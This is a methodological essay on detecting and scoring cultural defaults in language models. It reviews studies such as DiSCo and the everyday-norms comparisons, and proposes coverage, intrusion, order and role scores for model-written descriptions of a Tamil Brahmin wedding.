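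"A Punjabi wedding" makes a good control prompt. If the model describes Punjabi weddings almost the same way as Indian ones, and Tamil Brahmin weddings very differently from both, then its default Indian wedding is probably Punjabi. The wording of the country prompt needs testing too, because "Indian wedding" is a stock phrase in films and tourism, and "a wedding in India" might produce a less cinematic description.

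The researcher must also decide whether the prompt should name the practice or give information about the user. "Describe a Tamil Brahmin wedding" leaves no doubt about what the user wants. Someone who writes "I live in Chennai. Describe a wedding" could want to read about any wedding, so an answer with a white gown is a lesser fault. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses conversations with six levels of cue, from none, through details such as a French shop's website, to an outright statement of the user's country. Subtle cues are closer to ordinary use, but naming the practice is the cleaner way to measure steerability.

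### Choosing between everyday customs

DiSCo, the test in which about 35% of models' default choices were British or American, also has a graded design. Arora and colleagues adapted its 304 questions on food, family and leisure from BLEnD, an older benchmark of everyday knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, each belonging to one of 12 cultures: Algeria, Assam, China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Northern Nigeria, South Korea, Spain, the UK, the US and West Java. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?" the options are eggs (US), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (UK). The options shown to the model don't include these culture labels.

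The study tested six models at four levels of context. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, none of which is among the strongest now available.

| Level | What the prompt adds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Nothing | The UK and US together get about 35% of choices |
| C1 | The user's location | 43% to 57% of choices match the location |
| C2 | The location and a request for a "locally appropriate" choice | 50% to 66% match |
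| C3 | A fact about each option, but no location | Nearly the same choices as at C0 |

Random choices would match the location 25% of the time, so naming a place clearly has some effect. Explicitly asking for something local raises the match rate a little further.

For the default, Arora and colleagues calculate a selection distribution that allows for how often each culture's option was available. If the option for culture *c* appeared *a*(*c*) times and the model chose it *s*(*c*) times, then

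share(*c*) = [*s*(*c*)/*a*(*c*)] / Σ [*s*(*k*)/*a*(*k*)]

where the sum covers all 12 cultures. The shares add up to 1, and equal treatment would give each culture 1/12, or 0.083. On average the UK got 0.182 and the US 0.170, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 0.030 each.

Every question has four options, so the 12 selection rates average about 0.25 and add up to about 3. Multiplying one of these shares by 3 therefore gives the approximate rate at which models chose an option when it was available. That rate was about 55% for the British options and 9% for the Northern Nigerian ones.

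Two further measures describe what happens when the prompt names a place. Compliance is the proportion of answers that match the named place.

signal lift(*c*) = compliance at C1 − default rate at C0

prior stickiness = 1 − compliance at C2

Signal lift ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 for the UK, depending on the model, but only from 0.25 to 0.37 for Northern Nigeria. Stickiness ranged from 0.34 to 0.50 across the six models. By culture, it was highest for Northern Nigeria (0.59), Ethiopia (0.52) and Assam (0.45).

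Arora and colleagues also compared four high-resource cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) with those three low-resource ones. The gap between the groups grew in every model, from 0.10–0.12 at C0 to 0.15–0.19 at C2. They conclude that asking for local choices helps well-documented cultures most and makes the inequality worse.

This conclusion probably comes from a change of units. The C0 gap is a difference between shares, which average 1/12. The C2 gap looks like a difference between compliance rates, which averaged 0.60. The three low-resource cultures averaged 0.48 compliance at C2, so a gap of 0.17 would put the high-resource cultures at a plausible 0.65. Multiplying the C0 gap by 3 puts it on the same scale and gives roughly 0.29 to 0.37. If so, naming the place cut the gap by about half.

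Signal lift seems to have the same problem. Models chose British options 55% of the time when they could. Adding a lift of 0.58 to that default rate would put compliance above 100%, so the calculation must have subtracted a figure closer to the 0.182 share. With matching units, naming the location raised the choice of Northern Nigerian options by about 0.19 to 0.31, and of British options by only 0.07 to 0.21. These figures are rough because they apply the average default to every model, but they reverse the published ranking.

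Low-resource cultures still end up worse off after prompting, even if it helps them more. When the prompt specified that the user was in Northern Nigeria and wanted something local, the models picked another culture's option 59% of the time.

"Stickiness" suggests that the models fell back on their defaults in those cases, but the index can't show this. It counts every choice that doesn't match, so a model choosing at random would score 0.75. Some mismatches aren't mistakes. If the prompt places the user in the UK and the model picks porridge, the answer counts as non-compliant, although many British people eat porridge for breakfast. Arora and colleagues didn't give the test to people from the 12 cultures, so a realistic ceiling for compliance is unknown.

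Checking which country a model's wrong answers fit is a better test of a default. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) did this for factual questions that state the place, such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). They could still give fewer wrong American answers overall, because they make fewer errors. For example, a model that is wrong on 30% of questions, with a tenth of its errors American, wrongly gives the American answer 3% of the time. A model that is wrong on 10%, with a fifth of its errors American, does so 2% of the time. Still, the more accurate models' errors look less like random gaps in knowledge and more like a default.

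### What DiSCo's default is a default for

Arora and colleagues treat any departure from equal shares as bias, but it is hard to see why each culture's ideal share should be 1/12. They count Indonesia and West Java as two cultures, although West Java is part of Indonesia, and give Assam the same target as China. Weighting by population would raise China's target far above the rest.

All the prompts were also in English. Someone who asks in English what people have for breakfast is more likely than average to be in Britain or America, so toast may be a reasonable guess at what they want to know. Arora and colleagues list other languages as future work.

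They also read the C3 result as evidence that the default is deeply entrenched, because supplying facts about all four options barely changed the choices. But telling a model that eggs are popular in the US and porridge in West Java gives it no reason to prefer either, since the question doesn't say where the people are, so keeping the original answer is sensible. C3 does show how much the order of the facts matters. The models picked the option whose fact came first 28% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When only the order changed, GPT-5.4 Nano chose the same culture in just 36% of cases.

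The closest evidence on the step from "Indian" to "Tamil Brahmin" comes from Assam, Northern Nigeria and West Java, which are regions within countries. But India and Nigeria aren't among the 12 cultures, so the data can't show whether a model gives an Assamese user a pan-Indian answer. Indonesia and West Java are both included, so any questions that offer both answers could show whether a model picks the national one for a user in West Java. The data are public, so this analysis would take little work.

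### Societies that look too alike

A forced choice shows which culture's custom a model picks, but not how different the model makes the cultures look. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling measured this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* by comparing models' estimates with survey responses from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations (such as arguing at a party), from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Four models then estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

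The study uses ratings of appropriateness rather than schemas of what normally happens, so it provides only indirect evidence about wedding descriptions. Its advantage over DiSCo is that it compares the models with people.

Compression is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means the model understates how much societies differ. The ratio doesn't show whether the model correctly identifies which societies are more accepting and which are less. To measure that, Eriksson and colleagues use the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages.

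Both measures are necessary. Suppose, for example, that three societies rate arguing at a party at −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a perfect correlation because it puts the societies in the right order, but its compression is 0.4 because the differences between them are too small. A model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 has no compression but reverses the order.

| Model | Compression | Mean correlation across societies | Nearest named society when the prompt names none |
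| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | United States |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | United States |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | Australia, then the United States |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | United States |

So the models understated the measured differences between societies by more than half, and were poor at identifying which societies differed. Random variation in the survey explains only a little of this. Correcting for it raises compression to between 0.47 and 0.54, and correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

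The weak correlations are a more serious finding than the low compression, which can simply reflect good guessing. An estimator with little information about a society does best to stay close to the average. If guesses correlate with the truth at *r*, their squared error is smallest when their compression is also *r*. For GPT-5, the best compression would be about 0.27, but the actual figure was 0.49. By this standard, the models exaggerate the differences between societies. Telling them to emphasise how societies differ would bring compression closer to 1, but would probably make the estimates worse.

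Compression is also separate from consensus inflation, where models agree too strongly about a single country. Within a society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so they do not compress all their ratings.

Most cultural benchmarks would miss the problem. Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. A model can do this well on each country while estimating the differences between countries poorly, because people in most places agree about which behaviours are worse than others. A wedding test has the same weakness if it awards points for a bride, a groom, relatives and a feast.

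The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours. This explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviours, but it fits the idea that people leave the obvious unsaid. For weddings, it would mean that models describe arranged marriage and dowries, which people argue about, more accurately than who sits where at lunch.

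The survey used convenience samples, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because GPT-5's estimates of students' ratings specifically had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' actual answers, compared with 0.28 for its general estimates.

### A default that resembles the model's own America

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared these ratings with the ones each model had given for the 90 societies. The nearest match was the United States for three of the four models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, at an average distance of 0.16 points on the scale, with the United States just behind at 0.17. Treating the United States as a typical country doesn't explain this result, because its profile ranked between 40th and 81st of the models' 90 national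 profiles in closeness to the average of the others.

When the same ratings are compared with people's survey answers instead, the real United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness, depending on the model. The default therefore resembles the model's version of America more distinctively than it resembles the answers of actual Americans. Part of the reason may be that all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did on average, which would make the models' America look stricter.

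A researcher can compare the model's description of "a wedding" with its description of "an American wedding", then compare both with the weddings Americans describe. A model might respond to both prompts with the same cathedral, string quartet and five-tier cake. It would then be defaulting to a film version of America, which would also misrepresent Americans who have small weddings in back gardens.

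### Separating the name from the language

Writing the prompt in the local language can also steer a model, and this effect is easy to confuse with the effect of naming a place. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the two by asking for advice in English and in the local language, with and without the user's country. Stating the country made a large difference in all three models tested. The language mattered less, and its effect varied. When prompts in both languages stated the country, Claude's answers were less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini appeared to associate local languages with more personal autonomy.

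In a seven-country comparison, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that prompts in English and in local languages got culturally sensitive answers at almost the same average rate, about 47.5%. That average hides differences between countries. The local language did better in all three European countries, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and English did better in Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The study suggests this may be because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. Seven countries and such small differences are not enough to establish that explanation, but they are a reason not to assume that prompts in Tamil will produce better descriptions of Tamil weddings.

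In the everyday-norms study, which covered 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using local languages seemed to help. It removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in compression, and correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most on compression, from 0.41 to 0.82.

A model's answers can differ more between societies without being more accurate. Suppose a model gives lower ratings whenever it answers in Turkish and higher ratings whenever it answers in German. Prompting about each country in its own language would then make Turkey and Germany look more different, whatever the model has learned about either.

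To test for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. GPT-5.4 had a compression of 0.36 when asked in English and 0.75 when asked about each country in its own language. When the questions about all four countries were in just one of these languages, compression again averaged about 0.36, so the whole improvement came from using a different language for each country. The extra variation fitted the surveyed differences somewhat better in two of the four models, but by no more than the standard error.

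Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Language can't distinguish them, so the model has to rely on the country's name. Eriksson and colleagues compared the difference each model estimated between the two countries with the difference in the survey. A slope of 1 would mean the model recovered the full survey difference. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so the models recovered practically none of it.

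Iyers and Iyengars both speak Tamil, so a model could improve a great deal when the prompt switches from English to Tamil and still describe the same wedding for both communities. Researchers should therefore include at least one pair of communities that share a language.

### When naming a culture narrows the answers

Steering can also replace a default with a cliché. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, a small study for an AAAI symposium, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like…". For each of five concepts, they collected 20 metaphors with no culture named and 20 each for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. A second model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure how far apart any two metaphors were.

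The prompt asked the model to avoid clichés. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death involved a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. When it named China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The metaphors were more than twice as varied when the prompt named no culture as when it named India or China. Naming Japan, however, made them slightly more varied than naming no culture.

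A graded wedding study should therefore record how much the descriptions vary at each level, as well as which elements they contain. If 75 of 100 community members mention the Kashi Yatra and the model mentions it every time, in much the same words, the model has the right schema but misrepresents the community by making it look more uniform than it is.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the metaphors produced when no culture was named were closer to the American ones than to those of the other four countries. They were closer to the American metaphors in six of 20 comparisons and to another country's in two, with no clear difference in the other 12. The greater similarity to American metaphors was clearest for death and time, and absent for family.

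Even the positive results may only reflect which metaphors contain cultural symbols. Metaphors for India or Japan tend to mention things that mark them as Indian or Japanese, such as stepwells, and Chang and colleagues found that the default metaphors usually lacked such symbols. If the American metaphors also lacked them, the default and American sets would look close without sharing any particular idea of death. Removing the obvious cultural markers before measuring the distances would help to settle this.

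### Why studies name different defaults

Put side by side, these studies seem to disagree about whose culture is the default.

| Study | What the model had to do | Default found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | Choose a place to talk about, in 24 languages | Countries where people speak the prompt's language, then Japan and the US |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | Answer factual questions that depend on the country, in 11 languages other than English | The US |
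| Arora and colleagues | Choose one of four customs, in English | The UK and the US |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Rate everyday behaviour, in English | The model's own version of the US |
| Miao and colleagues | Guess the user's country, or read a measurement from a picture | The US for the country, metric units for the measurement |
| Chang and colleagues | Complete a metaphor, in English | The US for some concepts |

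Much of the disagreement comes from which defaults each design can detect. DiSCo has no Japanese options, so it could not have detected a Japanese default. Mor-Lan and colleagues' main measure counts only American answers, so it would also miss one. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues let the model name any country, but a model can name a country without using its schema.

The strength of the American default also varies by topic. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models questions such as what the emergency phone number is. In languages other than English, 50% of the answers included the American one. Coincidences, such as Indonesia and the United States both having a drinking age of 21, would alone produce 26%. The excess was between 23 and 30 percentage points for questions on government, infrastructure and language, but only 7 points for leisure and culture. A strong American default on questions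 about government is therefore weak evidence of a similar default in descriptions of customs such as weddings.

Studies also differ in what they count as an American answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues count any response that includes the American answer, even one that gives a Korean user the dialling codes of Korea, the United States and Japan. Responses of this kind were the most common type of American answer, at 17.5% of all responses. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. In a forced choice like DiSCo's, the model can't give several countries' answers, so every time it chooses the American option it rejects another culture's.

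Miao and colleagues' results show that even one model can have different defaults for closely related questions. When given no clue about the user, most models declined to guess a country, and those that guessed usually said the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B gave that answer 94% of the time. But when models had to state a temperature or a distance, they mostly used metric units, which Americans generally don't use. A researcher who asked only about countries would therefore have predicted the wrong units.

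The developer's nationality doesn't reliably explain the differences either. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave eight psychological tasks to American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. Neither the model's origin nor the prompt's language consistently moved the answers towards the expected culture. In some tasks the effect was the reverse of the human pattern.

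A model's default culture could vary with the task and the language of the prompt, so reporting a single default is too vague to be useful. The same model could choose Japan when told to pick a country's wedding traditions, describe a white wedding when asked in English for "a wedding", and describe a Tamil wedding when asked in Tamil. To predict which elements will intrude on a description of a Tamil Brahmin wedding, the researcher needs the model's default for open descriptions in the same language.

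## Scoring an open description for substituted and missing elements

The researcher now has a tested list of what belongs to the local wedding, a set of descriptions by members and a good idea of the model's default script. The next step is to score the model's paragraphs. Multiple-choice questions would be much easier to mark, but Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to rely on them. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, they asked eight models about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, using the same questions in two formats. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right answer from four options 99% of the time in English. But when the models had to explain the customs in two to four sentences, a native judge found that most of them fell far short on accuracy and cultural detail.

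Psychologists were scoring open text for cultural intrusions decades ago. In 1979, Margaret Steffensen and two colleagues had Indian and American adults read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding, and rewrite them from memory. As Steffensen (1981) explains in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, the team divided the letters into idea units, meaning single statements, and checked which ones each reader had recalled. Both groups remembered more of the letter from their own culture and added more details that suited it. They distorted the foreign letter more, sometimes by replacing a custom with a similar one from home. Since both groups read both letters, a difference in difficulty between the letters can't explain the result.

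A model describing a wedding has no original letter to reproduce. The researcher needs lists of elements instead, one for each script.

### Listing the elements

The local list contains the elements that community members agree belong to the wedding. The dominant list contains the elements of the script that might replace the local one, such as those found in at least half of the model's descriptions of "an Indian wedding". Elements on both lists go in a separate column. Here is a short invented example for the Tamil Brahmin wedding and the north Indian wedding shown in films.

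| Local only | Dominant only | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kashi Yatra | Groom arrives on a horse | Priest |
| Swing ceremony | Sangeet | Sacred fire |
| Nine-yard sari | Red lehenga | Garlands |
| Bride sits on her father's lap | Hiding the groom's shoes | Feast |
| Thali | | |
| Ring-in-a-pot game | | |

Shared elements don't count towards either score because they don't show which script the model used. Including them would also make the gap in coverage look smaller. Suppose a model mentions all four shared elements and two of the six local ones, while members mention all four shared elements and four of the local ones. The gap is 2/6 on the local elements alone but 2/10 if the shared ones count too.

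The sangeet moves to the shared column if most members accept it as typical of their weddings. Otherwise it stays in the dominant one.

The researcher should fix the lists before reading any of the descriptions to be scored, because lengthening a list afterwards can easily change the result. If a description includes three of the four dominant elements, the model's intrusion rate is 0.75. Adding eight northern customs that hardly anyone mentions would cut the rate to 3/12, or 0.25, for the same description.

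Each possible source of intrusions needs its own list. Uzor and colleagues did something similar with the wrong options in their multiple-choice questions, which were Western defaults, customs from another ethnic or language group, or generalisations about Africa as a whole. A Tamil study could likewise keep separate lists for the white wedding, the filmed north Indian wedding and perhaps a generic South Indian one. Some elements will change columns between comparisons. Garlands, for example, are shared with the north Indian script but not with the white wedding.

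### Coding the descriptions

Two or more members of the community then read every description and mark which elements it includes. They should not know the hypothesis or have written any of the descriptions. Their coding sheet should list all 14 elements alphabetically, without showing which script each one comes from.

The coders also must not know who wrote each description, because someone who expects a model to get Tamil weddings wrong will find more mistakes in its text. Mixing the descriptions and removing names helps, but coders may still recognize a model by its polished prose. After coding, the researcher should ask the coders to guess the author of each text. If they guess right much more often than chance, a helper can rewrite the descriptions as plain lists of who does what, in order, for a second pair of coders.

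Several decisions need a written rule:

- "Unlike northern weddings, there is no sangeet" mentions the sangeet but doesn't put one in the wedding, so it is not an intrusion.
- "Some families also hold a sangeet" needs a code of its own. The researcher can calculate the results with and without such cases.
- If the text says "mangalsutra" for the thali, the coder marks the necklace as present and records the word.
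- Coders should judge what happens, whatever the text calls it. An evening on which both families perform choreographed dances is a sangeet even if the model gives it a Tamil name.

The researcher next checks whether the coders agree. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) did this in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, a study of how Black and white American schoolchildren understood a letter about a scene in a lunch queue. Black pupils more often read the scene as an exchange of ritual insults, and white pupils more often as a fight. Two raters agreed on 96% of decisions about which idea units a pupil's summary contained. They agreed on 94% of decisions about intrusions (phrases or sentences not directly related to anything in the letter) and similar reinterpretations.

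High percentages can be misleading when an element is rare. Suppose two coders each mark shoe-hiding in 5 of 100 descriptions and agree on 94. They would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, *κ* = (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37, which is poor. The coders both marked only two of the eight descriptions that either of them marked. If each coder had marked the element in half the descriptions, 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. The researcher should report kappa for each element and rewrite the rule for any element with a low kappa.

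Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate an agreement figure when they developed their categories of misrepresentation, because they considered such judgements subjective. That is reasonable for deciding whether a story feels wrong, but readers should mostly agree on whether a groom arrives on a horse.

### Coverage and intrusion

With the coding done, the two main scores are simple:

local coverage = local-only elements mentioned / local-only elements on the list

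intrusion rate = dominant-only elements mentioned / dominant-only elements on the list

Coverage is one minus the omission rate, and the intrusion rate is the number of intrusions divided by the length of the dominant list. As an invented example, suppose a model's description includes the thali and the swing but also a horse, a sangeet and a red lehenga. It has two of the six local elements and three of the four dominant ones. In this example, members writing at the same length average 4 local elements and 0.5 dominant ones.

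| | Model | Members | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local coverage | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Shortfall of 0.33 |
| Intrusion rate | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | Excess of 0.625 |

The shortfall and the excess are the results that bear on the hypothesis. They are better reported separately, because a combined number could give the same score to a thin description and one that mixes two scripts.

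These scores also don't show whether the dominant elements replaced the local ones or appeared alongside them. To find out, the researcher can pair elements that serve the same purpose. The groom's horse and the Kashi Yatra both open the day, the lehenga and the nine-yard sari are both the bride's dress, and each script has a game. In this description, the horse and the lehenga replace the Kashi Yatra and the sari, so they are substitutions. The sangeet has no local counterpart, so it is an addition. The father's lap and the ring game are missing, and nothing replaces them.

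The model replaced two of the four missing local elements with elements from the dominant script. A developer would probably want to know this, because a model that wrote a vague description would also have omitted all four but replaced none.

The control for vagueness swaps the lists and applies the same scores to descriptions of a Punjabi wedding by the model and by Punjabis. If the model's coverage is only 0.05 below the Punjabis', vagueness can't explain its 0.33 shortfall on the Tamil wedding.

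### Putting an interval on the scores

One description could be a fluke, so suppose the researcher has 40 descriptions from the model and 40 from members, with the same averages as before. The invented counts for the dominant elements are below.

| Element | Model's descriptions | Members' descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sangeet | 38 | 12 |
| Groom arrives on a horse | 34 | 2 |
| Red lehenga | 32 | 4 |
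| Hiding the groom's shoes | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 20 |
| Average per description | 3 | 0.5 |

The resampling method described for Smith's salience index also works here, with descriptions in place of informants. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer resamples the model's 40 descriptions and the members' 40 separately, then recalculates the excess intrusion and the shortfall in coverage. The interval for each measure is the range that contains the middle 95% of its results.

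The intervals depend on how the elements are spread across descriptions. Suppose 10 of the model's descriptions have two intrusions, 20 have three and 10 have four, while 24 of the members' descriptions have none, 12 have one and 4 have two. The interval for the excess is then about 0.55 to 0.70. If the local elements are spread similarly, the interval for the shortfall is about 0.28 to 0.38. With 10 descriptions from each side instead of 40, in the same proportions, the interval for the excess would widen to roughly 0.47 to 0.78.

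The computer has to draw whole descriptions rather than single elements, because some elements tend to appear together. A model that has put the groom on a horse is probably more likely to add a sangeet, so four elements in one text are not four independent pieces of evidence. If the researcher used several prompt wordings, the computer should draw the wordings first, then descriptions within each.

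Uzor and colleagues also used 10,000 resamples, but they compared a model's English and Igbo answers to the same questions. Because those answers were paired, they resampled the per-question differences. A member's description and a model's don't form a natural pair, so the wedding study has to resample the two groups separately.

The method understates uncertainty when no one mentions an element. If none of the 40 members mentions shoe-hiding, none of the new samples will include it either, and the interval will contain only 0%. But even if 7% of members would mention an element, a sample of 40 will miss it about 5% of the time.

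Resampling descriptions also doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of elements, which matters a lot with a list of four. Dropping shoe-hiding from the invented example raises the excess from 0.625 to 0.72, and dropping the horse lowers it to 0.57. Reporting the range over all single-element omissions takes one line and would show whether one famous custom accounts for the whole result.

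### Order and roles

A description can contain every local element and still get the wedding wrong, for example by putting the swing after the thali or having the priest tie the thali instead of the groom. Computer scientists who study scripts have ways of scoring both errors in order and errors in role.

The simplest way to score order is to check one pair of steps at a time. *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings* (2013) used about 30 short descriptions of each everyday activity, such as going to a restaurant, and tested whether a program could identify which of two events normally comes first. *proScript* (2021) collected 6,400 partly ordered scripts, which allow some steps to happen in either order. Some steps in a wedding can also happen in either order, so the researcher should score only those pairs whose order nearly all the members who sorted the cards agreed on.

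Suppose a model mentions the garlands, swing, thali, seven steps and ring game, and members agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs these steps form. If the model swaps the swing and the thali, it gets eight of the nine right and scores 0.89. If it moves the swing to the end, it gets up to three pairs wrong, so a bigger mistake lowers the score more. The score includes shared elements because two scripts can contain the same steps in a different order.

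Coders should record the order in which events happen, which may differ from the order in which the text mentions them. A writer may begin with the thali because it is the climax, then describe what came before.

The coding sheet needs one more column to record who does each step and to whom. *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021) reports a role error in OpenAI's GPT-2, which confused attending a wedding with getting married. One script it produced included the step "present your wedding present to the guests". On a checklist, that script would get credit for mentioning a present. The role score is the share of mentioned steps that the right person performs, with members' descriptions again as the baseline.

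The order and role scores apply only to steps that the description includes. A text that mentions just the garlands and the thali has only one pair of steps to order, so it could easily score 1 for order. The researcher should therefore report both scores alongside coverage.

Outsiders can also connect correct steps with the wrong reasons. Steffensen had an American woman read part of the Indian letter one clause at a time. The letter's writer said that the groom's family had caused no trouble, even though he was their only son. The American inferred that he was marrying beneath him. The Indian reader knew that the parents of an only son are in a strong position to make demands, so their restraint was worth mentioning. A list of elements would miss this mistake, but coders can mark each "because" or "so that" in a description as right or wrong, provided members agree on the reason, which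 they may not for the Kashi Yatra.

### Chains of steps from a model

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored sequences of customs on a large scale. They prompted GPT-4o for if-then statements about life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. The 65 subtopics included what happens before, during and after a wedding. Each statement links two actions and has a label for whether the same person performs both. In this format, a Tamil wedding custom might be written as "if the groom sets out for Benares, others stop him". The model then filled in the steps between the two actions and added steps after them, producing chains of several actions.

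Two native speakers from each country judged samples of this material. They marked whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country's culture, and whether each chain was coherent. The table gives the percentage of positive judgements.

| Country | Correct, English / local language | Culturally specific, English / local language | Coherent chain, English / local language |
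| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 86.9 / 85.2 | 80.8 / 59.1 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 89.2 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 13.4 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Indonesia | 81.0 / 70.7 | 40.0 / 42.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |
| Japan | 88.3 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 55.9 | 42.9 / 63.9 |

The Arabic results for Egypt are a good reason to keep these scores separate. Almost 90% of the chains were coherent and 83% of the statements were correct, but only 13% of the statements were specific to Egypt. A coherent sequence can contain nothing local, or even belong to another culture. For example, a horse, garlands, a fire and a feast also make a coherent wedding. A wedding study should compare the model's order of events with the order members gave, which is a stricter test than coherence.

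Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge more coherently in English. For coherence itself, though, English did better for China and Egypt and worse for Indonesia and Japan. The Japanese result probably has more to do with length than language. The 50 chains in each sample contained 451 statements in English and 220 in Japanese, or about 9 and 4.4 per chain if the chains didn't overlap. If one bad link spoils a chain, and links fail independently, the share of good links is roughly

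0.429^(1/9) ≈ 0.91 in English and 0.639^(1/4.4) ≈ 0.90 in Japanese

The gap is 21 percentage points for whole sequences but almost disappears for pairs of steps. Scoring whole sequences penalises a model for giving more steps, which is a strong argument for scoring pairs.

The native speakers also judged only what GPT-4o produced. Nobody listed what an Indonesian wedding should contain, so the study can't show which steps the chains left out. Its percentages are closer to measuring accuracy than local coverage.

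Another part of the study supports asking coders about specific elements. Two people from each country rated stories from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence. For stories in the local languages, their ratings correlated at 0.7 to 0.9. For English stories about Indonesia, the correlation was 0.4 for cultural relevance and 0.2 for the other two. Broad ratings can evidently be reliable or very unreliable, and the researcher won't know which until the coding is finished.

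### One plot with local names

Even a careful list of elements can miss a dominant script that appears in the plot. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and did the same for 235 other nationalities, collecting 50 stories for each and 11,800 in total.

The stories were full of national symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but most had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and restores the connection by organising an event such as a festival. In some of the Indian stories, the main character instead wants to leave the village for an education, though many of those characters also return.

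Rettberg and Wigers read the Norwegian stories and marked the plot points by hand. In these stories, a young woman in a village by a fjord or mountain goes into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance, often by bringing the village together. They contrast this with the folktales about Askeladden, the Ash Lad, who leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

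These stories would have scored highly on a checklist of Norwegian elements because they include the fjord, the spirit and the heroine's name. Scoring them against a list of plot steps gives a very different result, because "returns to the village" replaces "leaves home for good". The wedding equivalent would be a text in which guests gather, the couple say their vows, everyone eats and the dancing begins, with a Tamil word attached to each step. Coders should therefore judge what happens and who does it before they look at the vocabulary.

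The study is good evidence that gpt-4o-mini, an older model, repeats a plot across countries. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for only a few countries and sampled stories from many others. They found little new after about ten stories from a country, but they did not report how many of the 11,800 stories fit the plot, and one of them did most of the reading.

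Askeladden also isn't a fair baseline. Norwegians asked today for a 1,500-word story might well write about someone returning to a village, and few would write about winning a princess. The origin of the return plot is also unclear. Rettberg and Wigers point to the films of the American Hallmark channel. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films found that in 40% the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up, which makes an American source plausible. Testing this would require coding stories by Norwegians and Americans for the same plot points.

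### Counting clichés separately

A model can also score well on coverage and intrusion by adding a lot of exotic detail. The invented figures below add a second model to the earlier example.

| | Model A | Model B | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local coverage | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intrusion rate | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Clichés per description | 1 | 6 | 1 |

On the first two rows, model B does at least as well as members. But its descriptions are full of temple bells, ancient chants, jasmine on the evening air and cups of filter coffee. These don't come from the north Indian script, so they don't count as intrusions. A developer who looked only at coverage and intrusion would conclude that model B needed no more work.

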